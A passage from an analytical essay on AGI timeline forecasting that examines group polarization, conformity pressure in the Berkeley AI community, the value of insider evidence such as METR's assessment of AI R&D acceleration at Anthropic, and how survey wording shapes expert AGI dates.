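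The people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Disagreement within the groups shrank. Both changes appeared in the private answers as well as the group decisions, which suggests that people had changed their minds rather than just being polite.

Sixty-three people is a small sample, and all three issues mix facts with values. Luskin and colleagues analysed a much larger body of evidence from 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which ordinary citizens discuss public policy in small groups. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601. They found that groups did not routinely polarize, and the faint pattern they did find was towards moderation.

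Sunstein had already noticed that groups in these polls did not seem to polarize. He attributed this to the material organisers give participants, which presents competing claims on each issue, whereas people in a typical polarization experiment have only the arguments they brought with them. Luskin and colleagues also stress that their events differ greatly from everyday conversation. They say most ordinary political talk is between like-minded people who avoid the few subjects they disagree about.

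The Deliberative Polls are a better guide than the Colorado groups to a Berkeley reading group that assigns the best case for AGI after 2050 and spends an hour discussing it. The Colorado groups are the better guide to one where eight people who expect AGI by 2032 compare their views over dinner.

### A lopsided pool of arguments

Psychologists have two main explanations for why groups polarize. According to persuasive arguments theory, people who lean one way know more arguments for their side than for the other. Each person knows only some of these arguments, and discussion lets everyone hear the rest.

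Suppose five housemates know six arguments for AGI by 2035 and two against between them. Each housemate knows two of the arguments for and one of the arguments against. They all started from even odds, and each argument for doubles the odds while each argument against halves them, so everyone begins the evening at 2 to 1, or 67%. By the end of the evening they have shared all eight arguments, and everyone is at 16 to 1, or 94%.

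No housemate gave a bad argument or took one too seriously. But suppose there are four more good arguments against, which nobody in the house has heard. With six on each side, the right answer is 50%, and the discussion moved all five housemates further from it. Discussion inside an epistemic bubble can therefore leave people with less accurate views than if they had kept their thoughts to themselves.

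The theory also predicts when groups will not polarize. If a group contains two camps, each should hear arguments it lacked, and they should move towards each other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that created such groups. The camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also occurred, but was small by comparison. Sunstein describes an experiment with six-person groups, each with three people from each side. The two sides came together most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where everyone had presumably heard the arguments before.

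AGI dates would be obscure to most people, but they are a familiar controversy in Berkeley. Someone who has argued about them every week since 2019 has already heard most of the arguments, so another dinner conversation should barely change their forecast. The largest shifts should come in a newcomer's first few months.

### Comparison with peers

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they have a bit more of whatever their group admires, and they don't know how much that is until they hear from the others. A student who expects AGI by 2040 may have the boldest forecast in her university department. At a party in Berkeley, she finds that everyone else says 2032. If she thinks of herself as someone who takes AGI seriously, her forecast now seems too cautious to her, and she may start saying 2031.

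Sunstein distinguishes this from conformity, which would only move a person to the middle of the group. People who compare themselves with others want to differ from the average "in the right direction and to the right degree", a phrase he quotes from the psychologist Roger Brown.

People who learn others' positions without hearing any arguments shift about half as much as people who have a full discussion, which supports this explanation. But Sunstein points out that other people's positions are also evidence, so this finding doesn't settle the matter. The student may have moved to 2031 because she wanted to impress people, or because she thought they might know something.

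Social comparison makes short timelines more extreme only in communities that admire short timelines. In the 2020 argument over cascades in Berkeley, one participant said that the respectable position was a medium or long timeline. In a community like that, social comparison would push people toward longer timelines.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, the usual authority on which explanation is right, found that both processes usually operate together and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Sunstein cites it for his claim that both explanations have "massive support", and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, cites it for the view that both have held up over time. The 11 mostly German experiments also gave somewhat more support to the role of arguments.

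Supporters of the persuasive arguments explanation had made a stronger claim. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. It was a reply to the critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivates people to shift and that arguments make shifting easier.

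More recent work suggests that whether arguments or the group's average position polarizes people depends on how hard they are thinking. Sieber and Ziegler (2019), in *Group Polarization Revisited*, varied how persuasive the arguments were, what people heard about the group's average position, and how able or motivated they were to think about the issue. Arguments mattered more to people with high ability or motivation, and the group's average mattered more to the rest. A third experiment, with real discussions, supported the finding about motivation. If this applies to timelines, professional forecasters should polarize mainly through arguments, while people who are too tired or unmotivated to think hard about the issue should mainly follow the average.

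### When becoming more extreme is rational

Group polarization can result from sound reasoning. Suppose five people start with even odds on AGI by 2035. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, which raises their probability to 67%. When they meet and pool their evidence, the odds double five times from even, to 32 to 1, so all five should leave at 97%. A psychologist who measured their opinions before and after the meeting would record 30 points of polarization, all of it justified by the evidence they shared.

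If all five had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and they should stay at 67%. Most real groups fall somewhere in between:

| Separate pieces of evidence among the five | Odds after pooling | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

A group that reaches 97% on the basis of one report has double counted that report. An observer who knows only that the group went from 67% to 97% can't tell whether it double counted evidence.

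Begby makes the general case with an argument from symmetry. Philosophers mostly accept that you should become less confident when someone with similar evidence and abilities disagrees with you, because the disagreement makes it more likely that you made a mistake. By the same reasoning, you should become more confident when such a person agrees with you. People who do this will polarize whenever they talk to those who share their view.

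This defence works better for growing confidence in one claim than for a switch to a bolder one, as Begby recognizes. Hearing that your friends also expect AGI by 2035 is a reason to be more confident in that forecast, but a much weaker reason to start predicting 2028, unless some of their evidence favours the earlier year.

Agreement should also raise a person's confidence only to the extent that she didn't already expect it. Suppose one of the five people is at 67% and is about to ask a second person what their evidence showed, and that evidence points the right way two-thirds of the time. There is a 56% chance that the second person's evidence will agree with hers, raising her to 80%, and a 44% chance that it will disagree, lowering her to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, those outcomes average 67%, where she already is. If she could tell in advance that the conversation would make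 her more confident, she should be more confident now.

Someone who moves to Berkeley usually knows beforehand that people there expect AGI soon, and should already have taken that into account in their own forecast. Meeting those people is a reason to expect AGI even sooner only if their arguments turn out to be better than expected. If each year's newcomers predictably leave expecting AGI sooner than they did when they arrived, either they underestimated those arguments or something other than evidence is changing their forecasts.

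Repetition may partly explain why groups become more extreme after discussion. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) controlled how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing an opinion made people's opinions more extreme, especially when group members adopted and repeated one another's arguments. Someone who often explains why they expect AGI by 2030 may grow more confident each time, even without hearing anything new.

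### The cost of dissent in Berkeley

Critics of the Bay Area often mean that people there are afraid to disagree, which is a cruder charge than polarization. In his classic conformity experiments, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. People answering alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer, the people being tested were wrong 36.8% of the time. These errors fell by three-quarters when one other person answered correctly. In similar experiments, people who could answer privately also made far fewer mistakes.

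Fear of disagreeing can increase polarization by keeping some arguments out of the discussion. If the five housemates had shared their arguments for AGI by 2035 but kept quiet about the ones against, each would have known six arguments for and one against, and would have ended the discussion 97% confident instead of 94%.

Berkeley has some of the conditions for group polarization. In a summer 2022 guide for newcomers, ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism community, wrote that most people there took threats to human survival very seriously, had short AGI timelines, or both. They warned that anyone who did not share the prevailing focus on humanity's long-term future might feel alienated. The two main shared offices were selective about members, and rejected applicants might never learn why they were turned down.

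In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley set out to discover what people there found hard to say. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked more casually with around 30, and turned the experiences of about ten into short anonymous sketches. Most worked on AI alignment to some extent. They gave several reasons for holding back:

- A young safety researcher avoided asking stupid questions, because he had come to find mentors and thought they would dismiss him if he seemed dumb.
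- A man who wondered whether the movement was making "sketchy assumptions" about AI found the question hard to face. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it, and he feared that they would drift away if he left.
- Another had doubts about a deal between Anthropic and Google, but did not raise them with friends at Anthropic. He might apply for a job there.

The rewards for fitting in can be just as informal. One interviewee met an established professional by chance, made a good impression, and got an invitation to an office party he hadn't known about. Several leading alignment researchers were there, and talking to them gave him ideas for his own work. He compared the experience to a computer game in which meeting the right character unlocks the next event.

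These accounts suggest that some people in Berkeley censor themselves, but they are weak evidence about timelines. None of the sketches describes anyone hiding a late date for AGI. The visitor included some of them because they were surprising, and a few interviewees no longer stood by what they had said when the sketches were published. People can also be penalized for dissent elsewhere, as an economics lecturer might be for telling the department that AGI will arrive in 2029.

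One reader who had made several working visits to the Bay Area agreed with this description. The reader said that at almost every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's own office, and at any moment more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. The reader had not seen this in Boston, Oxford or Washington, even while doing similar work there. In such a setting, people would hear and repeat the same arguments many times. Disagreement is also more awkward when they will see each other at work. Sunstein reports that people shift more when they find the other members of a group friendly, likeable and similar to themselves.

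Moving a discussion online doesn't necessarily reduce polarization. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, psychology students discussed issues such as affirmative action and nuclear power, some at computers in separate rooms and others face to face. The researchers told some students to think of themselves as members of a group and others as individuals. Polarization was greatest among students who could not see one another and thought of themselves as a group, and least among those who could not see one another and thought of themselves as individuals. Many LessWrong users know one another only online and share a strong identity as rationalists. But they have more time to check an argument than people in a laboratory discussion.

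### Measuring a group before and after

The most direct evidence would be a like-minded group's AI timelines before and after a fellowship, a conference or a single discussion, but nobody seems to have published this. Surveys of the community at one moment can't replace it, because people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to join. Departures can also change a group's average. If five friends have medians of 2030, 2032, 2034, 2040 and 2054, their average is 2038. If the person with the 2054 median leaves, the average falls to 2034 without anyone changing their mind.

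A training programme such as MATS could easily collect the evidence. It could privately ask both participants and applicants who narrowly missed a place for a full forecast before the programme starts and again when it ends. Both groups would see the same news about AI in that time, so any difference in how their forecasts changed would probably come from the programme. The organisers could also have some participants exchange only dates and others only arguments, which would help separate the effect of social comparison from that of persuasion.

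A test of polarization also needs groups that lean late. If the explanation is right, discussion should push early-leaning groups earlier and late-leaning groups later. A seminar of economists who expect AGI around 2070 should finish with later dates, just as a Berkeley reading group should finish with earlier ones. Other causes would leave a different pattern:

| Cause of the shift | Group that leans early | Group that leans late |
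|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | Moves earlier | Moves later |
| Early dates are easier to argue for | Moves earlier | Moves earlier |
| News of faster progress in AI | Moves earlier | Moves earlier |

Mock juries offer a precedent for one side being easier to argue for. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 such juries, with over 3,000 members, deciding how much a company should pay in punitive damages. Juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand, even when that figure was low, whereas simple polarization would have made low awards lower. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. For example, wanting to send the company a powerful message is a more persuasive reason than wanting to send it a slightly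 weaker one.

Early AGI dates may have the same advantage among people who worry about AI. "We may have only three years" is a call to action, and a colleague who answers "more like 25" can sound complacent. In a university department where people are wary of hype, later dates may have the advantage. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of news, researchers would need to compare people who discuss the news with people who follow the same news but don't discuss it.

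The test could also miss real polarization, because the effect is sometimes one-sided. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) reports an experiment in which small groups discussed how much to bet on a sports team. Groups that backed the favourite polarized more than those that backed the underdog, and neither of the two main theories readily explains why. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) later described polarization among the underdog groups as absent or much reduced.

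The proposed explanation is that people bet in dollars but argue about something else, such as how likely the team is to win. Suppose three people want to bet $3, $5 and $7, and put the team's chances at 60%, 72% and 78%. The middle person's bet is equally far from the other two, but her estimate is six points from the bolder person's and 12 from the more cautious person's. The two with the closer estimates form a majority at about $6, and the third gives in. If something similar happens when people argue about AGI, a sceptical group whose dates don't change would not prove that the enthusiasts changed theirs for good reasons.

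Recollections of the community's past fit polarization poorly. Garfinkel recalled that timelines lengthened between about 2017 and 2020, with little new evidence to justify the change. If discussion had polarized a group that already expected AGI soon, its timelines should have shortened. Polarization could still have shaped the forecasts of people who arrived later, but it can't be the only influence. The same would be true if early and late forecasters turned out to have moved in the same direction over the years.

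## The view that insiders know more

The four explanations so far trace the Bay Area's early AGI dates to how people there listen, copy and argue. A simpler explanation is that people near the leading AI companies expect AGI sooner because they know more. Some of them use new models before the public can, see which training methods are working, and talk every day to the people running the experiments. Many had also spent years thinking about AGI before most economists or journalists took it up. This difference in knowledge could explain the earlier dates without any appeal to social influence.

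### The few hundred people

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published shortly after leaving OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote, "You can see the future first in San Francisco." He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in the city and the AI companies, understood what was coming, and he counted himself among them.

Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could take over AI research, is mostly arithmetic. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together they made a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, by his rough comparison. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, helped by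 changes that would turn chatbots into agents.

In a closing note, Aschenbrenner wrote that everything in the series came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". The insider view can mean that insiders have evidence nobody else can see, or that they interpret the same evidence better than others do. Aschenbrenner's claim that his few hundred people "trusted the trendlines" is closer to the second version. Outsiders can check that kind of claim by working through the argument, but they have to take claims about private evidence on trust.

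Aschenbrenner thanked Holden Karnofsky, one of the most popular forecasters in Clarke's survey, for "formative discussions", so the two are not fully independent sources. One effective altruist objected that a story about a small enlightened group who have learned the truth sounds like a conspiracy theory and would put off the people it was meant to persuade.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

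By late 2026 there was much better evidence that insiders have relevant information others lack. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

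METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious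 bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. The public can't verify this finding, which may be the most important one for anyone's AI timeline.

The strongest evidence for the insider view is that METR's staff changed their expectations a great deal after seeing private data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff were already deep in the timeline community and knew its arguments and gossip. A bubble or a cascade would not predict their shift, because they saw new data while the people around them and the arguments they heard stayed much the same.

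However, the team also spent those eleven weeks inside the company talking to its staff. One member discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but turned it down, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz thinks the surprise was a mistake, since people at the AI companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that things were speeding up. On that view, outsiders could have had most of the benefit of the secret evidence by believing the people who had seen it.

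The headline figure depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. It comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. On that index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure could have arisen either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

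Some of what METR learned inside would lengthen a timeline. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". If insiders predict early dates because they know more, their private evidence should include findings like this that favor later dates, as well as findings that favor earlier ones.

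### What the secrets are worth in years

It is possible to estimate roughly how much difference the private models make. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models moved the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Suppose that AGI is ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and that any new pace holds steady:

| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Years until AGI | Where the pace comes from |
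|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No acceleration |
| 1.3 | 7.7 | Low end of METR's range |
| 1.7 | 5.9 | Before adding the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 | 5.3 | After adding them |
| 3 | 3.3 | High end of METR's range |

Adding the unreleased models brings the estimated arrival of AGI about seven months closer. METR's uncertainty about the pace spans more than four years, even with the private data. But Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. For that person, adding the unreleased models could cut the estimated time to AGI from ten years to about five.

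Most secrets of this kind also become public eventually, because companies release many of their models and outsiders can then test them. If private results fully explained the gap, outsiders' forecasts should follow insiders' with a delay of perhaps a year. A gap of decades that lasted through several generations of models would need another explanation, such as disagreement about what the models' scores mean for the rest of the economy.

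Private data can directly explain only the forecasts of the few people who have seen it. Someone in a Berkeley group house who has never worked at an AI company hears about unreleased models from friends, if at all. Believing those friends may be sensible, but it is deference, and it can start an information cascade as easily as any other deference.

### Google's insiders

Insiders outside Anthropic don't all agree with its staff. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

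Google reached this conclusion even though AI writes most of its code. According to figures from the same report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

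These facts are consistent if writing code is a small part of the job. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to build a new model, and the rest goes to things like waiting for experiments to finish, which faster coding does not shorten. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes only 3% of the original time, so the whole project takes 73% as long and runs 1.37 times as fast. If engineers spend half of the time they save on guiding and checking the AI, the project runs only 1.16 times as fast.

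Then, in an interview published on November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. He may have meant help with parts of the work, while the report was about the whole process. Google also released several new models in the weeks between the two, so things may have changed. Or the difference may come from the occasion, since a safety report is meant to reassure people that the company has its technology under control, while an interview about faster product launches is a chance to impress them.

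The view that insiders know more is too simple if insiders at two leading companies, each with their own private data, describe such different speeds. Anthropic may be speeding up more than Google, or the companies may measure speed differently. An outsider who hears only from San Francisco wouldn't know there was a difference to explain.

### How far to move on an insider's word

Most outsiders will never see the redacted evidence, so they have to decide how much to trust an insider's word. Suppose you think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2032, or odds of 1 to 4, and a researcher at an AI company tells you it will.

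A hypothetical researcher with nothing to gain would have an 80% chance of saying that AGI is coming by 2032 if it were, and a 20% chance if it weren't. Her statement is four times as likely if it is true, so a reader who started with odds of 1:4 (a 20% probability) would move to 4:4 (50%).

Now suppose that the researcher owns stock in the company, is trying to recruit you, and would lose standing among his friends if he sounded doubtful. He would say the same thing 95% of the time if AGI were coming by 2032 and 80% of the time if it weren't. Your odds rise by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises your probability from 20% to 23%. Even if he sees the same data as she does, you learn little of what he knows, because he would probably have said the same thing either way.

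| What you know about the insider | If they say AGI by 2032 | If they say later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to gain | 50% | 6% |
| Equally likely to be either kind | 30% | 6% |
| Would say much the same either way | 23% | 6% |

The right-hand column shows why a statement against the speaker's interest deserves attention. The stockholder rarely says that AGI will come later, but he is four times as likely to say so if AGI isn't coming by 2032 as if it is. His statement should therefore shift a forecast as much as the same statement from the disinterested researcher.

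The man may believe every word, but someone whose savings, friends and career all depend on a belief may find it hard to notice evidence against it.

It can also be hard to tell whether the belief or the interest came first. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024 and founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, that September. The firm bets that AI will be the main driver of global market returns over the next decade, and Fortune (2025) described it as a $1.5 billion hedge fund. Putting money behind a forecast is good evidence that the forecaster believes it. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a reason to defend his essays now, but it could have biased him when he wrote them only if he was already planning it.

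AI companies may gain by sounding cautious in a risk report, although critics usually assume that they gain by exaggerating. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

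A company that has set itself a warning threshold has a reason to report a number below it. An outsider should therefore ask what the speaker stood to gain by making the statement to that audience. A high number is stronger evidence in a risk report than in a pitch to investors, and Google's finding of no significant acceleration is somewhat weaker evidence because it appeared in a safety report.

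Even honest insiders may be unreliable sources, because knowing how their work feels is different from knowing how fast it is going. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a survey of its own staff, among other evidence, to judge how much AI was helping. METR (2026) thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions had framing problems, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also pointed out that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

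Researchers could separate knowledge from interest by surveying people inside one company. Its engineers and sales staff may own similar stock and go to the same parties, but only some of the engineers see the results of unfinished training runs. If those engineers expect AGI much sooner than everyone else at the company, private knowledge is probably part of the reason. If the sales staff give the same dates, either the knowledge has spread through the company or the dates were never based on it.

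### Whether crowding together helps people learn

Living near the AI companies gives people access to private knowledge and lets them hear about results quickly. Someone who learns that a training method has failed can tell a friend the next day and save them a month's work. Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study whether this fast sharing makes the whole community wiser.

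In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled people who repeatedly choose between options of uncertain value. Each person sees how well their own and their neighbours' choices turned out, updates their beliefs, and chooses again. In an information cascade, by contrast, people see one another's choices but not the results. Bala and Goyal showed that in a connected society, everyone ends up doing equally well in the long run, though they may all settle on an inferior option. One danger is that a run of bad luck in a "royal family", their term for a small group that everyone watches, can lead the whole society to abandon a good option. The few leading AI companies are in a similar position, because nearly everyone who thinks about AI watches their results.

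The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the simulations, groups in which every scientist saw every result agreed sooner, but groups with fewer links between scientists were more likely to agree on the truth.

A small example shows why. Five researchers are testing a new method against an old one that works half the time. The new method works 60% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each is 55% confident that the new method is better and will drop it if that confidence falls below 50%. Each researcher then tries it once.

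| Whose results each researcher sees | Chance that all five give up after one round |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | 32% |
| Their own and two neighbours' | 9% |
| Only their own | 1% |

When every researcher sees every result, three failures out of five are enough to make the whole group abandon the new method, so they never find out that the failures were bad luck. With fewer links between researchers, somebody usually keeps using the method, and their later successes can bring their neighbours back to it. If the researchers were completely isolated, 40% of them would give up after one failure and never hear that the method worked for someone else.

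Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was right, but it took until the 1980s for Robin Warren and Barry Marshall to revive it. If fewer people had heard about the study, more of them might have kept looking.

This seems to support the view that AI researchers should spread out, but only when learning is hard. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that fewer links help only when the group is small, the two options are nearly equal, and each experiment is too small to reveal much. Otherwise, well-connected groups are about as accurate and reach the answer sooner. In the example above, if each researcher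 tries the method 20 times instead of once, the chance that a fully connected group gives up after the first round falls from 32% to under 2%, which leaves almost nothing for isolation to improve. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor concluded that reducing communication is generally bad advice.

AI research fits some of these conditions better than others. Thousands of people work on it, which favours sharing. But the largest training runs are so expensive that a company can attempt only a few, so one unlucky failure could end a promising line of work. Secrecy may accidentally help here, because when Anthropic hides its methods, its rivals progress more slowly but are also more likely to try something different.

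The models apply less to AI timelines than to research. A group that wrongly believes in a method keeps testing it and seeing it fail, so if the Bay Area's researchers are too optimistic about today's language models, they should eventually learn this from their own experiments. They could go on for years ignoring a rival approach that they dropped too early, because they would no longer be getting evidence about it. Forecasters also don't have to pursue a method to learn about it, since a sceptic in Chicago can watch new language models succeed or fail as easily as a believer in Berkeley can.

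Zollman's scientists also report every result honestly, whereas AI companies announce their successes and tend to keep quiet about failed training runs. Friends at a party may hear about those failures long before the public does. If so, living in San Francisco would sometimes give people good reasons to expect AGI later than press releases suggest.

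## How large the gap in beliefs is, and whether it follows geography

In the best recent surveys, senior people in AI safety expect AGI about 17 years sooner than a broad panel of experts does. But the surveys used different definitions of AGI and did not compare respondents by city. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded, and some from who chose to work on AI safety.

### What the surveys found

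In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a much wider range of people. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founders created it because hardly anyone had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel started in mid-2025 with 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. All participants answer new questions every month, and the organisers plan to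 continue until 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and when they would expect this to happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a similar chance and a date of 2047.

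An older and larger survey shows how much answers can depend on the question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The commenter in the o3 discussion refused to update on these researchers' views.

| Who answered | When | What counted as AGI | Date with a 50% chance |
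|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on the market beats a top professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
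| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The latest date that anyone at the summit gave was 2045, so all 59 expected AGI before the median LEAP expert or superforecaster did.

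All of these dates may be later than people now expect. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had become slightly shorter. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. If everyone's dates have moved by the same amount, the gap is unchanged, but nobody has repeated both surveys to check.

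### How much the definitions could explain

The two surveys from 2026 differ in at least seven ways. Some differences make the gap look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller.

| | Summit survey | LEAP | Effect on the 17-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical jobs | Count | Don't count | Makes it look smaller |
| Jobs that AI must master | More than 90% of them | Every non-physical occupation | Makes it look larger |
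| How much of each job | All of it | 90% of non-physical tasks | Makes it look smaller |
| Whom AI must beat | Human workers | Someone better than 90% of their profession | Makes it look larger |
| Cost | Less than a person | Up to five times as much as a person | Makes it look smaller |
| Who decides that AGI exists | The forecaster | A majority of the panel | Probably makes it look larger |
| Futures with no AGI by 2100 | Included | Left out of the date | Makes it look smaller |

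One summit respondent thought their date would be one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to be the last obstacle. If the other respondents would have shifted their dates by a similar amount, the summit's median for computer jobs would be around 2031.

LEAP's date of 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel recognises AGI before 2100. In those futures, experts see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They give those futures an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This treats the median answers as if they all came from one person, which is only roughly right. With both adjustments, the gap would be more than 25 years.

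But requiring AI to master *every* desk-based occupation could push the panel's date back a long way. In an economy with 100 occupations, all desk-based, two forecasters might agree that AI will master the first 91 by 2033 and the other nine at a rate of one every two years. Both would answer 2033 if asked when AI will master more than 90% of occupations, and 2051 if asked when it will master all of them. A reporter who asked each forecaster a different one of these questions would find an 18-year gap, even though their forecasts are identical.

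Researchers' answers in 2023 show that wording can matter even more than this. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the researchers' dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon.

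The researchers' answers also depended on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI doing every task gave a combined answer of 2040, 17 years away. Those asked for the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years gave answers that implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. This 17-year difference is as large as the gap between the summit and LEAP.

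Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. But *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median researcher saw only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The first figure is an average and the second a median, so they needn't match exactly, but machines that outperform people at every task would also be able to do an AI researcher's job.

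The researchers' 2040 is the fairest figure to compare with the summit's 2033, because the summit's organisers asked for a year. The gap is then seven years, whereas using the researchers' 2116 would make it 83. The researchers' forecast was also made more than two years before the summit's. Their date for AI that can do every task had moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, so a few more months of news might have closed the seven-year gap.

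### A question with one definition

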